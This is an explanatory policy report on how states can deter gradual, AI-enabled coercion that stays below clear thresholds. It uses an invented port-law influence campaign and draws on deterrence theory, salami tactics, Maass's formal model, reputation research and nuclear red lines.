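# Deterring Gradual AI-Enabled Coercion When No Single Step Crosses a Clear Threshold

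## What is gradual coercion, and what does deterrence need?

Gradual coercion is pressure that one state puts on another through many small acts, each too minor to justify a serious response by itself. The acts can include harassment, forged recordings, fake news sites, trade delays and minor cyber intrusions, and the state responsible usually hides its role in at least some of them. Governments have long used deterrence against invasion and nuclear attack, discouraging these acts in advance by making them look unrewarding. Small acts are harder to deter. The problem is far older than AI, but systems that write, speak and hold conversations cheaply let a small team run more such acts at once and make each one look different. In *Conflict in the Gray Zone* (2024), the US National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for the American intelligence agencies, said that "more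 frequent, diverse, and damaging acts of coercion and subversion" were likely through 2030.

The following case is invented. A democracy of twelve million people plans a law that would stop a larger neighbour's state-owned company from running the democracy's main port. Parliament is due to vote in September.

- In February, forty social-media accounts join local groups in the port city. A language model runs all of them. Each has a name, a job and a memory of past conversations, and for weeks they discuss parking and school buses before anyone mentions the port.
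- In March, a website appears that looks like a regional newspaper. Most of its AI-written stories are accurate rewrites of agency copy. About one in thirty warns that the law will cost nine thousand jobs.
- In April, a journalist who covers the company receives six hundred messages in a weekend, no two worded alike. Several mention her daughter's school.
- In May, a recording circulates in which a junior minister seems to call dockworkers lazy. It is a voice clone, and the ministry denies it within three hours.
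- In June, fourteen thousand machine-written comments arrive in the public consultation on the law, and the committee loses two weeks sorting them.
- In July, the neighbour's customs officers hold fruit lorries at the border for four days over paperwork. The forty accounts and the newspaper site tell readers that the port law is to blame.

In September the government postpones the vote. By then every act has drawn some response. The platform has removed eleven accounts, the police have opened a file on the messages, and the foreign ministry has asked the ambassador about the lorries. No minister could have defended imposing sanctions or expelling diplomats over any one act, and no one can show which acts, if any, caused the postponement.

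### What deterrence needs

*Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020), a guide for military officers, distinguishes deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial. Punishment threatens to penalise an attacker afterwards, while denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, so that an attacker sees no point in trying. Theorists developed the distinction for armies, where denial meant convincing an attacker that its campaign would fail. In the port case, punishment might be a threat to freeze the neighbour's assets if it interferes with the vote, and denial might be a consultation system that accepts comments only from verified residents.

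Both differ from compellence, a term the economist Thomas Schelling coined in *Arms and Influence* (1966) for threats that make someone act, including threats that make them stop or undo what they have already begun. Schelling's chapter *The Art of Commitment* illustrates the difference with two cars. A driver who parks across a road deters others from coming through and need do nothing more, because the others decide whether to collide. A driver who wants the parked car gone has to drive at it so fast that only the other person can prevent the crash. A compellent threat therefore needs a deadline, which a deterrent threat doesn't, because without one the other side can keep putting off compliance. It also has to specify how much is enough, since "go back", unlike "stop where you are", leaves open how far.

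Compellence is harder than deterrence because the side that gives way must do so in public and loses face. Biddle cites a review by the political scientist Alexander Downes of five empirical studies, in which compellence succeeded only about 35 percent of the time. A success rate for deterrence would be harder to trust, since an adversary who does not act may never have meant to. The same problem applies to every claim that a policy "deterred" an influence campaign.

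A gradual campaign forces a defender to deter and compel at the same time. By late July, the government in the port case wants the remaining accounts gone, the fake newspaper offline and the lorries moving, which all require compellence. It also wants to prevent a seventh act, which requires deterrence. Each step the defender leaves unanswered shifts more of its work from deterrence to compellence, which is harder.

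Deterrence "happens in the mind of the potential aggressor", in the words of the strategist Karl Mueller, quoted by Biddle. For a threat of punishment to deter, then, the attacker has to know which acts the defender will not accept. It has to expect the defender to detect such an act and attribute it, which means establishing who carried it out to a stated standard of evidence. It also has to believe that the defender will then carry out the threat, and the threatened punishment has to outweigh what the act would gain. Finally, holding back has to spare the attacker that punishment, because a government that expects the same sanctions whatever it does has no reason to restrain itself.

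A defender must detect a hostile act, attribute it, and respond, and the chance of a penalty shrinks with each step. Suppose a defender detects half of all hostile acts, attributes half of those it detects, and responds to half of those it attributes. The attacker then faces a one in eight chance of a penalty. If it simply weighs the expected gain against the expected penalty, deterring it takes a penalty more than eight times as large as the gain. Eight times the gain from a fake newspaper may still be a small penalty. But detection and attribution rates for cheap, varied, covert acts can fall well below one half, and the required penalty grows as they fall.

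A defender cannot deter small acts by threatening enormous retaliation. Schelling observed that if the United States could make Moscow believe it would start a general war over every breach of etiquette, it could lay down any rules it liked. Nobody would believe such a threat. The penalties a defender would plausibly impose for small acts tend to be too light to deter them, and heavier ones tend to look like a bluff.

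Deterrence by denial requires less than deterrence by punishment. A platform that notices forty accounts acting in coordination can remove them without proving who runs them, and no foreign leader has to believe a threat of retaliation. But the defender still has to detect the accounts, and it has to fund this work every day, whether or not an attack comes.

### Red lines, tripwires and faits accomplis

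A red line is a stated limit whose crossing should bring a response. A tripwire makes that response likely or automatic. The standard example is the American garrison in Cold War Europe, which served two purposes according to Slantchev's university lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014). First, although the troops could not have won a land war against the Red Army, there were enough of them that the Soviet Union could attack only with a very large force, which would have left no doubt about its intentions. Slantchev compares this to plate glass, which nobody can walk through by accident. Second, the attack would have killed thousands of Americans, after which no president could easily have stayed out. Tripwires of this kind depend on visible damage, which influence operations seldom cause.

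A fait accompli is a limited gain that a state takes without consent, in the hope that the other side will accept it. Unlike a threat, it skips the bargaining and leaves the defender to choose between living with the change and starting a confrontation to reverse it. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) reports a count by the political scientist Dan Altman in which states since the First World War have been roughly nine times more likely to gain territory this way than by coercive threat. In the port case, the delayed committee is a small fait accompli because protest cannot recover the two lost weeks.

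Deterrence against such moves can decay without anyone noticing. An essay in The American Interest, written in 2014 after Russia seized Crimea, contrasts sudden, catastrophic failure of deterrence with gradual failure, in which a rival uses small crises that are hard to counter to show everyone that the defender will not keep its promises. NATO's deterrent against a full-scale attack on a member looked as strong after Crimea as before. In the essay's account, NATO had lost some of its deterrent at the edges, where it was unclear whether Russia had crossed a tripwire.

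### Salami tactics

Salami tactics are repeated small faits accomplis that add up to a large gain without provoking major retaliation. The phrase comes from Hungarian politics. In an address on 29 February 1952, Mátyás Rákosi, the country's Communist leader, told party members how their party, which won 17 percent of the vote in November 1945, had taken over from the Smallholders, who won 56 percent. In the English text, *How we took over Hungary*, "Salami Tactics" refers specifically to forcing the Smallholders to expel their own members, group by group. In March 1946, after more than 40,000 workers demonstrated in Budapest, the Smallholders expelled 21 deputies at once, and more expulsions followed.

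Rákosi also described making modest demands at first so that opponents would have no reason to unite. The Communists asked for government control of the banks before nationalisation, and took industry in four or five phases over several years. When TIME reported the speech in April 1952, it used the salami metaphor for this practice, quoting Rákosi on "demanding a little more each day", and the modern meaning follows that usage. Rákosi may not have coined the phrase. The historian Norman Stone suggests that it came from Zoltán Pfeiffer, an anti-communist opponent whose party Rákosi's government dissolved.

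The Hungarian case involved more force than the slicing metaphor suggests. Rákosi said that his party took complete control of the security police from the first day and would share it with nobody. Soviet troops were in the country throughout. Each step was small, but the people losing power knew it was backed by force, so Hungary does not show that small steps can overturn a government by themselves.

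Schelling brought the idea into deterrence theory and joked that a child must have invented it. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it, not yet "in" the water. If the parent lets that pass, he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water. Then he wades without going deeper, then goes a little deeper, arguing that it averages out because he moves back and forth. Soon the parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight. The parent meant the rule and the child understood it, but "in the water" had no exact boundary, and no single movement differed enough from the one before to be worth a fight.

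Schelling argued that commitments between states have the same weakness, because no government can define them fully and none will start a war over a few drunken soldiers who wander across a border. Below some threshold a commitment does not apply, and that threshold is usually unclear to both sides. So a challenger probes, and if it meets resistance, it says the trespass was accidental or unauthorised. If it meets none, it continues and treats the result as a precedent. Slantchev illustrates this with an imagined Soviet advance on West Berlin, from military advisers to tank brigades to a closed access road, asking after each move whether it counts as an invasion.

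The method can fail. Schelling thought that the Soviet Union had used it in Cuba until Soviet moves exceeded what the United States would tolerate. Maass, who also models the tactic formally, adds that it requires a lasting rivalry and the prospect of further slices, so an isolated grab does not qualify. The port campaign fits that description. Unlike the occupation of an island, however, a shift in a port city's opinion may reverse within months, so we need evidence on whether gains in influence accumulate as territorial gains do.

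### Coercion, subversion and persuasion

Coercion means using threats or pressure to make someone choose what they would otherwise refuse. Subversion means covertly weakening or steering a state from within, with or without a threat. Persuasion means changing people's minds by openly giving them reasons, so that they know the source when they weigh those reasons. A newspaper article signed by the neighbour's ambassador, claiming that the port law will eliminate nine thousand jobs, is persuasion even if the figure is slanted. Publishing the same article on the fake regional site is subversion because it hides who is making the claim.

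Definitions of political subversion differ slightly. The National Intelligence Council's *Updated IC Gray Zone Lexicon* (2024), which standardises terms for American analysts, limits it to non-violent means that are illegal in the target state. *A Measure Short of War* (2025), Jill Kastner and William Wohlforth's history of subversion between great powers, includes any "hostile, unwanted action" inside a rival state that aims to weaken its authority or change its policies. The American definition would exclude the forty accounts wherever fake profiles are legal. Concealment is the better test for influence operations, which are coordinated and usually deceptive efforts to shift opinion or political outcomes while hiding who is behind them.

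Most influence operations threaten nobody. They become part of coercion when they frighten people or make a decision harder or more damaging to take. The messages to the journalist contain no demand, but she and her colleagues can work out what would make the messages stop. The Council's lexicon calls such intimidation transnational repression when governments direct it across borders at exiles and diaspora communities. The voice clone and the flood of comments put pressure on the government itself by making the port law slower and more embarrassing to pass. The July posts support a threat made elsewhere. The customs service holds the lorries, and the posts link the delay to the law so that voters make the connection.

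The defender faces much the same deterrence problem in all of these cases. Whether or not the attacker threatened anyone, the defender has to set a limit, detect the act, attribute it and make a response believable. But a coercer has to let the victim know what it wants, as Biddle stresses, and that demand points towards whoever benefits from it. Covert subversion involves no demand, so the defender may have less evidence of who is responsible.

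### "Gray zone" and "hybrid"

Officials and analysts often call all of this "gray zone" activity or, in Europe, "hybrid threats". Hal Brands, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Paradoxes of the Gray Zone* (2016), defined gray-zone conflict as coercive and aggressive activity deliberately kept below the threshold of conventional war. The term spread quickly after an American special operations commander used the idea before Congress in 2015, and critics attacked it almost as quickly. Elkus argued in *50 Shades of Gray* (2015) that it lacked strategic sense. Michael Mazarr, who had written a book on the subject, defended it a week later in RAND's *Struggle in the Gray Zone and World Order* (2015). Elkus replied in *Abandon All Hope, Ye Who Enter Here* (2015) that a label for everyone from the Islamic State to Vladimir Putin was "hopelessly muddled".

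Stoker and Whiteside (2020), in *Blurred Lines*, want to abolish the terms "gray zone" and "hybrid war". They argue that the behaviour is not new, since Nazi Germany subverted Austria and Czechoslovakia before the Second World War, and that writers on the gray zone move between grand strategy and tactics without noticing. They worry most that the terms lead officials to confuse peace with war. In their view, a state is at peace unless it is in armed conflict, however badly its rivals behave.

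The critics are right that the terms are too broad, and the National Intelligence Council largely agrees. When it reviewed earlier definitions for its lexicon, it found that they were generally vague and that analysts applied the label to everything from nuclear weapons development to intellectual property theft. Even a clear definition leaves some cases open. The Atlantic Council's *Scoping the Gray Zone* (2022) notes that the same act may count as gray-zone activity or ordinary statecraft, depending on its target and intent. A category that includes both assassination and fake newspapers cannot guide a government's response to either. The strict division between war and peace does not help much here either, because it correctly places the whole port campaign in peacetime but gives the government no guidance on what to do in July.

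This report uses "gray zone" to mean hostile state activity below the level of armed conflict. The term does not imply how harmful an act is or what response it deserves. Where European bodies use "hybrid threats" in roughly the same sense, the report keeps their term. "Hybrid threats" differs from "hybrid warfare", which American analysts reserve for gray-zone activity that a state coordinates with conventional military operations.

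## Why does a defender let each small step pass?

The government in the port case could have retaliated harder after any of the six acts. In a model by the political scientist Richard Maass, a rational government would often show the same restraint. The model, set out in the appendix to *Salami Tactics*, treats each step as a short game. The attacker decides whether to take a small gain. If it does, the defender then decides whether to accept the loss or retaliate, with sanctions or by force. The outcome depends on the attacker's leaders' estimates of seven quantities.

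| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| i | Influence that the attacker gains and the defender loses | 2 |
| c | Cost of the step to the attacker | 1 |
| xS | Further gains that the attacker expects to follow | 3 |
| xR | Further losses that the defender expects to follow | 3 |
| v | Chance that retaliation reverses the gain | 0.4 |
| r | Cost of retaliation to the defender | 5 |
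| u | Punishment that retaliation inflicts on the attacker | left open |

### Working through the model

The calculation starts with the defender's choice because the attacker has to predict it. If the defender accepts the step, it loses i now and expects to lose xR later, for a total of 5. If it retaliates, it loses r, and with probability 1 − v the attacker's gain stands and the defender loses the same 5 as well. Its expected loss is then 5 + 0.6 × 5, or 8. In general, the defender accepts whenever r exceeds v(i + xR), the loss it can expect retaliation to prevent. Here r is 5 and retaliation would prevent an expected loss of 2, so the defender accepts.

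If an attacker foresees that the defender will accept a step, it takes the step whenever i + xS exceeds c. In the example, it gives up 1 for an expected gain of 5. If it foresees retaliation, it takes the step only when (1 − v)(i + xS) exceeds c + u. With retaliation, it can expect to keep 0.6 × 5, or 3. Subtracting the 1 it gives up leaves 2, so the step is still worth taking if the punishment, u, is below 2.

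If the attacker takes ten such steps, with the same numbers each time, the defender accepts all ten and ends up 20 worse off, four times what it would have lost by retaliating once. Each decision was reasonable given the numbers the defender had. But those numbers included an xR of 3, which means the defender expected only one or two further steps each time. If it had known at the outset that nine more were coming, xR would have been 18, and retaliation would have saved an expected 8, enough to justify losing 5 by retaliating. With these values, the defender retaliates as soon as it expects six or more further steps. An attacker therefore gains a great deal by making each step look like the final one.

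To deter the step, the defender needs a response that would make it lose less than 2 and the attacker lose more than 2. If the defender stood to lose more than that, the attacker would know that it won't respond. Few responses hurt one side so little and the other so much. The requirement is this demanding because retaliation reverses the gain only four times in ten. If it did so eight times in ten (v = 0.8), the defender could deter the step with a response that made it lose 3.9 and the attacker only 0.1, because the attacker could no longer expect to keep enough of the gain to make up for its own losses. This is consistent with Slantchev's argument that a credible threat doesn't have to hurt the opponent more than it hurts the side making it.

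Maass merges the two sides' calculations into one inequality, r > v(c + xR − xS), and derives from it five circumstances that favour salami tactics: retaliation would cost the defender a lot, it is unlikely to reverse the gain, the step itself costs little, the defender has little fear of further steps, and the attacker expects to take more. The inequality can hold even when one of the two conditions behind it fails. In the example, it holds for any r above 0.4, yet a defender whose retaliation cost 1 would still retaliate. The inequality shows which way each quantity pushes, but the separate conditions are better for predicting what either side will do.

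### Florida, Georgia and Crimea

Between 1810 and 1819 the United States took Florida from Spain in steps it could mostly disown. In 1810 President James Madison sent an agent, William Wykoff, to encourage an uprising in West Florida. Rebels seized the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge that September, and Madison annexed the surrounding districts a month later. In March 1812 another agent, George Mathews, took a border town and Amelia Island with seventy Georgians and nine Floridians who called themselves "Patriots". When Britain protested, Madison disavowed Mathews but told the governor of Georgia not to make the Patriots return what they had taken. Mobile surrendered without a fight in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson seized every remaining Spanish fort except St. Augustine, and the next year Spain signed a treaty ceding Florida.

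All five of Maass's conditions held. Retaliation would have been ruinous for Spain, whose South American colonies were in revolt and whose European neighbours had agreed in October 1818 to refuse it military aid. Spain could not realistically restore its authority after its forts fell. The United States committed only a few agents, some frontier militia and one short expedition. American leaders also kept Spanish fears down. President James Monroe rebuked Jackson sharply enough to convince Spain's negotiator that the general had acted on his own, while Secretary of State John Quincy Adams used Jackson's conquests to press for a treaty. As for further gains, the United States renounced any claim to Texas in the treaty, but six years later Adams instructed his envoy in Mexico to propose moving the border west.

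Russia's gains in Georgia and Ukraine followed a similar course. For years Russia subsidised the separatist budget of South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia, and handed out Russian passports there. In August 2008 a five-day war detached South Ossetia and Abkhazia from Georgia. The United States flew a Georgian brigade home from Iraq and sent humanitarian aid, but did nothing more. Russian forces have since moved border fences forward at night, each time creating another small fait accompli.

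In February 2014, soldiers in unmarked uniforms set up checkpoints between Crimea and mainland Ukraine, then took the parliament, airports and military bases. Putin suggested they were local self-defence groups who had bought Russian-looking uniforms in shops. He admitted only afterwards that Russian servicemen had backed them. According to the Strategic Studies Institute's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and nearly all its navy, and suffered one casualty. American leaders quickly ruled out force.

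They did not rule out sanctions, and Maass thinks that Putin probably expected them. Crimea therefore illustrates the harder branch of the model, in which an attacker moves despite expecting retaliation. By the end of 2015, Russia's prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev, put the cost of sanctions at more than $100 billion. Any such estimate is uncertain because falling oil prices also hurt Russia over the same period. Putin may have expected a lighter penalty, since oil still sold for about $100 a barrel into August 2014. By seizing Crimea, Russia secured the naval base at Sevastopol and stalled Ukraine's progress towards NATO, and Putin's approval rating rose by about twenty points. Sanctions had almost no chance of returning Crimea, so they could deter the seizure only if the harm they threatened outweighed these gains.

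Maass chose both cases because they fitted the model's assumptions, and he left it to later research to examine cases where states held back. His two cases illustrate how the mechanism works but don't test how often it operates. Both also involve steps that stayed small. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, shortly after his article appeared, and the United States responded with a continuous supply of arms. Inkstick Media's *Beneath the State* treats the invasion as evidence that the tactic has hard limits.

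### How far does evidence about territory carry over?

Dan Altman's data suggest that Florida and Crimea were not oddities. According to PoliSciData's summary of the published study, his nine-to-one ratio of faits accomplis to coercive threats comes from 112 land grabs between 1918 and 2016 and 13 cases in which a publicly declared threat led a state to cede territory. The ratio leaves out failed attempts, so it doesn't establish that a land grab is more likely to succeed than a threat. States may simply attempt land grabs more often. The 13 cases also exclude any private threats that worked.

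Dan Altman's *Evolution of Territorial Conquest after 1945* finds that challengers since the Second World War have increasingly picked small areas with few inhabitants and no garrison, then tried to avoid a war over them. They sometimes misjudge the risk of war. The New Books Network's summary of his *Taking Territory* (2026), a book based on 175 conquest attempts, attributes many wars since 1945 to faits accomplis that went wrong.

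This evidence applies best to influence operations where it concerns the attacker's choice of method. States that could issue demands often prefer to take something small that they expect no one to fight for. A government that would rather not openly threaten its neighbour over a port law has the same reason to act first and leave the neighbour to respond.

Gains in influence are harder to measure than gains in territory, and easier to lose. Everyone can see who holds an island, but in the port case nobody, including the people running the forty accounts, can measure how many votes the accounts moved. The motives may also differ. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that since 1945 actors have more often seized territory "to be seen seizing it", often because of career incentives within militaries. A covert operation wins no such public credit, although the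 officers running it may still want to impress their superiors. Altman's figures therefore support the claim that states like faits accomplis, but they don't measure the combined effect of a series of small influence operations.

### When retaliation cannot undo the gain

For influence operations, Maass's v, the chance that retaliation reverses the gain, is close to zero. Retaliation can sometimes recover land, and a government can press its neighbour to release detained lorries. But if a dockworker believes that the port law will destroy nine thousand jobs, freezing the neighbour's assets will not change his mind. Taking the fake newspaper offline stops new readers from finding it but does not change what earlier readers believe.

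With v at zero, the expected saving v(i + xR) is also zero, so the defender accepts any step if retaliation costs it anything at all, even if it foresees many more steps. The defender that expected nine more steps had good reason to retaliate when v was 0.4. At a v of 0.02, the same defender saves an expected 0.4 by retaliating and should spend no more than that. Fading opinions make i smaller, which is a reason to worry less about each act, but they don't make retaliation any better at reversing those acts.

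The model predicts that the defender will accept every influence operation, whatever its size and however many follow. Governments do sometimes retaliate, so the model must be missing something in the defender's calculation. The punishment u counts only in the attacker's calculation, so the defender gains nothing from hurting the attacker unless that also reverses the attacker's gain. In the model, punishing one step therefore has no value in discouraging the next. Maass himself recommends planning a range of punishments and showing vigilance against repeated steps, which makes most sense if punishment can affect what the attacker does later.

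To add the missing value to the model, suppose that retaliation prevents an amount d of later losses even when it fails to reverse a step. The defender should then retaliate whenever r is less than v(i + xR) + (1 − v)d. When v is zero, retaliation is worthwhile if r is less than d. In the ten-step campaign, a response to the first step with r = 5 would be worthwhile if it prevented three of the remaining nine steps. The case for punishing small influence operations early therefore depends almost entirely on whether retaliation reduces later losses, and by how much.

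### Punishing one step to prevent the next

The usual reason to think d is large is reputation. Schelling argued during the Cold War that if the United States left one Soviet probe unanswered, the Soviet Union would probe more boldly elsewhere. Economists later worked out this logic with a puzzle about a chain store, and *Rational Appeasement* (Treisman, 2004) applies the puzzle to states.

A chain has branches in several towns, each with a local competitor deciding whether to open. The chain threatens a price war against any that do. In the last town, a price war would only lose money, since no competitors remain to frighten off. The last competitor knows this and opens. A price war in the next-to-last town therefore cannot frighten anyone either, so that competitor opens too, and the same reasoning applies in every town back to the first. Reinhard Selten, who devised the puzzle in 1978,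 called it a paradox because real chains do fight. In 1982 Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, showed how fighting could make sense. If competitors see even a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars, a chain that hates them can gain by fighting early to pass for one that enjoys them, since yielding once would reveal that it doesn't.

A defender facing salami tactics can use the same bluff. If it considers only the current incident, it may lose more than it gains by expelling diplomats over a voice clone. But if the neighbour is unsure how much the defender minds expelling diplomats, one expulsion makes the neighbour think another is more likely.

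Defenders learn from small steps as well. *Fear, Appeasement, and the Effectiveness of Deterrence* (Gurantz and Hirsch 2017) models a defender that fears what its opponent will do later. Under some conditions, even a very minor transgression works as a test of the opponent's future belligerence. An opponent that goes ahead despite a threat of war gives the defender reason to fear what it will do next, and that fear makes the threat believable. In Maass's terms, the act raises xR. Fake accounts are a poor test because governments with modest aims use them too.

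Treisman thinks the reputation argument leaves out the resources that fighting uses up. If a state with limited resources faces several potential challengers, fighting the first may leave it unable to deter the second. Even a resolute state would then yield to the first challenger, so others learn nothing about its resolve from the concession. He credits selective concessions with slowing the decline of the British Empire, and argues that Habsburg Spain hastened its own decline under Philip IV by fighting for its reputation regardless of the drain on its resources. He quotes Machiavelli, who warned that yielding to a threat brings further demands but added that the rule applies "where you have but one enemy".

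The objection is weaker for the port government, which has one main enemy. But a defender can exhaust itself on the early steps of even a single campaign. The analysts who would trace the April messages are probably the ones the government will need for the May recording, and an investigation thorough enough to justify sanctions could occupy them for months.

*When to Appease and When to Punish* (Levine and Ohanian, 2024) gives a further reason to wait. In its model, a challenger can make a small probing attack and then a larger one. Some challengers want the small gain so badly that no threat would stop them, and some of those want nothing else. A defender that punishes every probe spends effort on opponents who were about to stop anyway. A defender that has no need to prove its strength does better to let the probe pass and commit to punishing the larger attack, with a penalty equal to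 what the challenger would gain from both. When challengers doubt its strength, a strong defender may punish the probe to prove it, but in that case the threat has already failed to prevent the probe.

Levine and Ohanian give Turkey as an example of an opponent who stopped. Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, met a negligible response, and in the following 49 years never launched a larger attack on Greece or the Greek part of the island. They argue that Russia looked similar in 2014 and that only the invasion of 2022 revealed its broader aims. On this reading, NATO was right to hold back over Crimea. By contrast, Olink (2025) treats the Georgia and Ukraine crises of 2008 and 2014–2022 as failures of resolve.

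The argument for waiting has two weaknesses. Levine and Ohanian identify each opponent's type from what it did next, which a government deciding in 2014 could not have known. They also describe the West as not responding to Crimea, although the sanctions were costly by Medvedev's own estimate. The argument has a more serious weakness when applied to salami tactics. Waiting is worthwhile because the defender can impose the postponed penalty when the large attack comes, but a campaign of small steps may never include one. The port government would have waited from February to September for an act that deserved the full penalty, and lost the vote in the meantime.

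### Do reputations for firmness exist?

Scholars disagree about whether governments judge each other by past conduct at all. *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), by the political scientists Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, reviews the arguments that they don't. Ted Hopf found that Soviet leaders drew no conclusions about Europe or East Asia from American behaviour in more remote regions. Daryl Press found no sign that Nazi leaders in the 1930s or American policymakers in the Cold War predicted an opponent's behaviour from its earlier retreats. Jonathan Mercer argues that when an adversary backs down, leaders attribute it to circumstances rather than weakness.

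Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think these researchers looked at the wrong moment. Once a crisis begins, leaders concentrate on new information such as troop movements. By then, the other side's past conduct has already shaped their view of what it cares about, so they have no need to mention it. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, had concluded from British behaviour since the Suez crisis of 1956 that Britain would negotiate over a colony rather than fight. A historian who studied only the weeks after the invasion would find no direct evidence that reputation mattered, though it had helped to cause the war.

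Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's statistical study, reported in *What American Credibility Myth?* (2016), compares how states behaved in past disputes with how often they faced new ones. States that gave in were twice as likely to face another challenge, while states that fought through to victory faced fewer challenges. Backing down emboldened the same opponent most, and other observers to some extent. That finding supports punishing early, because salami tactics pit the same two states against each other repeatedly.

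The political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain disputes it. Her research found that the success of American threats since the Second World War did not depend on whether the United States had carried out earlier ones. In a reply in War on the Rocks, she defends testing that narrow claim because people make it when they say that failing to bomb Syria encouraged Putin to invade Ukraine. In *The Credibility Myth Revisited* she adds that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo do not actually measure reputation. She has a point, because their study records what states did and infers what others came to believe. A state that gives in may attract further challenges because it is weak, whatever others think of its resolve. Their result did, however, hold up under a range of statistical checks.

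Fighting can also damage the reputation it is meant to build. *Dovish Reputation Theory*, a dissertation that draws on survey experiments with the public and with British members of Parliament, among other evidence, argues that a war can leave a country tired of fighting and that foreign governments notice. Even so, a 2020 review article, *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, describes recent books as a step towards consensus that reputation matters, with more attention to the conditions under which it does. Schelling thought that the impression made on Moscow justified the loss of 30,000 American lives in Korea. Even Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo suggest that, without an adversary comparable to the Soviet Union, losses on that scale would now be far too high for such a benefit.

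These studies measure resolve by a state's willingness to risk war. No government will risk war over a fake newspaper, so for influence operations the studies support at most the looser claim that an opponent who gets away with something is more likely to try again. The size of d for these operations remains unknown.

It may also depend on how much the response hurts the defender. In Maass's model, retaliation that does the defender little harm is preferable because the defender will actually use it. Olink points out that states show resolve by matching words with action, and that economic measures, which generally cost less and carry fewer risks than military ones, show less of it. If the port government could impose a sanction without hurting itself, the sanction would be credible every time, but the neighbour might learn very little from it about the government's resolve. A sanction that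 hurt the government's own exporters would show more resolve, but the neighbour would have good reason to doubt that the government would impose a second.

A response builds a reputation only if the neighbour knows which act prompted it. When the platform removed eleven accounts, their operators could not tell whether the government had requested the removal or a spam filter had flagged the accounts. If ministers expelled two diplomats in October, the neighbour might think the expulsions were a response to the lorries, the voice clone or an unrelated spy case, and would not know which act to avoid next time.

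## Where do red lines and tripwires fail?

If the port government had announced in January that it would expel two diplomats over any forged recording of a minister, the neighbour would have known what the October expulsions were for. But a red line also implies that other actions will bring a milder response, or none. If the threat covers only forged recordings, an attacker can still use fake newspapers and customs delays with less to fear.

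*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) describes international crises as contests in which a challenger looks for gains it can simply take, called faits accomplis, while its adversary sets red lines to prevent them. Four weaknesses in a red line invite a fait accompli. A line is arbitrary if nothing distinguishes it from the possible limits on either side. It is imprecise if the two sides can disagree about which acts cross it, and unverifiable if the defender cannot establish that it was crossed. It is incomplete if the challenger can get what it wants without crossing it.

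### Four weaknesses in nuclear red lines

Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons illustrate each weakness. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to 3–5 percent for most power stations and about 90 percent for most bombs.

In 1984 President Ronald Reagan asked Pakistan's ruler, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, not to enrich uranium above 5 percent, roughly the top of the range for reactor fuel. Nothing important changes between 5 percent and 6, and a government that has tolerated 6 will struggle to justify a crisis over 7. Pakistan went far beyond the limit within a few years, and American aid continued until 1990. But the United States might have tolerated the breach of a better-chosen limit too, because it needed Pakistan to pass weapons to the Afghan resistance.

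Israel's promise not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East was imprecise enough to leave it room to build them. In November 1968, during negotiations over the sale of American fighter jets, the Pentagon official Paul Warnke asked Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, what "introduce" meant. Rabin answered that a country had not introduced a weapon if it had neither tested it nor publicly acknowledged it. By that definition, Israel could build a bomb without breaking its promise.

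A ban on building a weapon is hard to verify because the work can go on in small, ordinary-looking buildings. Iraq ran a large secret enrichment programme in the 1980s, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. Limits can also fail when they cover only one route to a bomb. In the 1970s, American officials trying to stop Pakistan concentrated on plutonium, and in 1978 they got France to abandon the sale of a plant for extracting it. By then Pakistan was already building centrifuges to enrich uranium.

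The port government would have trouble avoiding all four weaknesses at once. A limit of one hundred fake accounts is arbitrary, and a ban on "serious interference" is imprecise. The government could rarely verify that the neighbour was obeying a ban on accounts run by its intelligence service. A ban on forged recordings of ministers is clear and fairly easy to check, but it leaves the neighbour free to publish forged letters. Fixing one weakness often makes another worse. A longer list of forbidden acts shows the attacker more clearly what is still allowed, while adding a general clause to cover the gaps brings back arguments over what counts as a violation.

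### The 90 percent line for Iran

In *A Redline for Iran?*, Brewer and Miller (2021) urged the Biden administration to consider which Iranian nuclear advances it should threaten force to prevent, and they chose enrichment to 90 percent. They wrote in December 2021, when Iran was enriching to 60 percent and probably needed about a month to make enough material for a bomb. Every president since George W. Bush had said that all options were on the table, but none had needed to decide exactly what would trigger military action.

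A red line at 90 percent enrichment avoids most of the four weaknesses. The number is not arbitrary, because most bombs require uranium of that grade and it has little civilian use. Instruments can measure enrichment, and inspectors could check it at the plants Iran had declared, though not at a secret one. The line is incomplete because it does not cover turning the uranium into a warhead. Brewer and Miller expected a missile-deliverable weapon to take another year or two, and noted that inspectors don't track that stage. The line also comes late, since uranium at 60 percent has already undergone nearly all the enrichment a bomb needs.

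Other proposals put the line earlier or later. Hymans and Gratias compare President Barack Obama's position that Iran must not have a nuclear weapon with Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's position that it must not have the capability to make one. They argue that Netanyahu's position implicitly treats a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, as equivalent to the bomb itself. Hymans prefers to draw the line at a nuclear test, which nobody can overlook. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, finds much of the case for this line convincing. He doubts that Iran could acquire weapons without an acknowledged test, as Israel did. He also doubts that anyone would believe Iran if it called a test peaceful, as India did in 1974, when the reaction was mild.

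Lebovic's main complaint is that all these lines measure capability when the real disagreement is about intentions. During the Cold War, American hawks and doves argued over missile numbers because they held different beliefs about Soviet aims. When Soviet concessions in the late 1980s changed the hawks' minds about those aims, they stopped worrying about the numbers, although the structure of the Soviet nuclear force had changed little. A count of fake accounts likewise gives the port government some idea of what the neighbour can do, but little idea of whether the neighbour wants to delay one law or bring down the cabinet.

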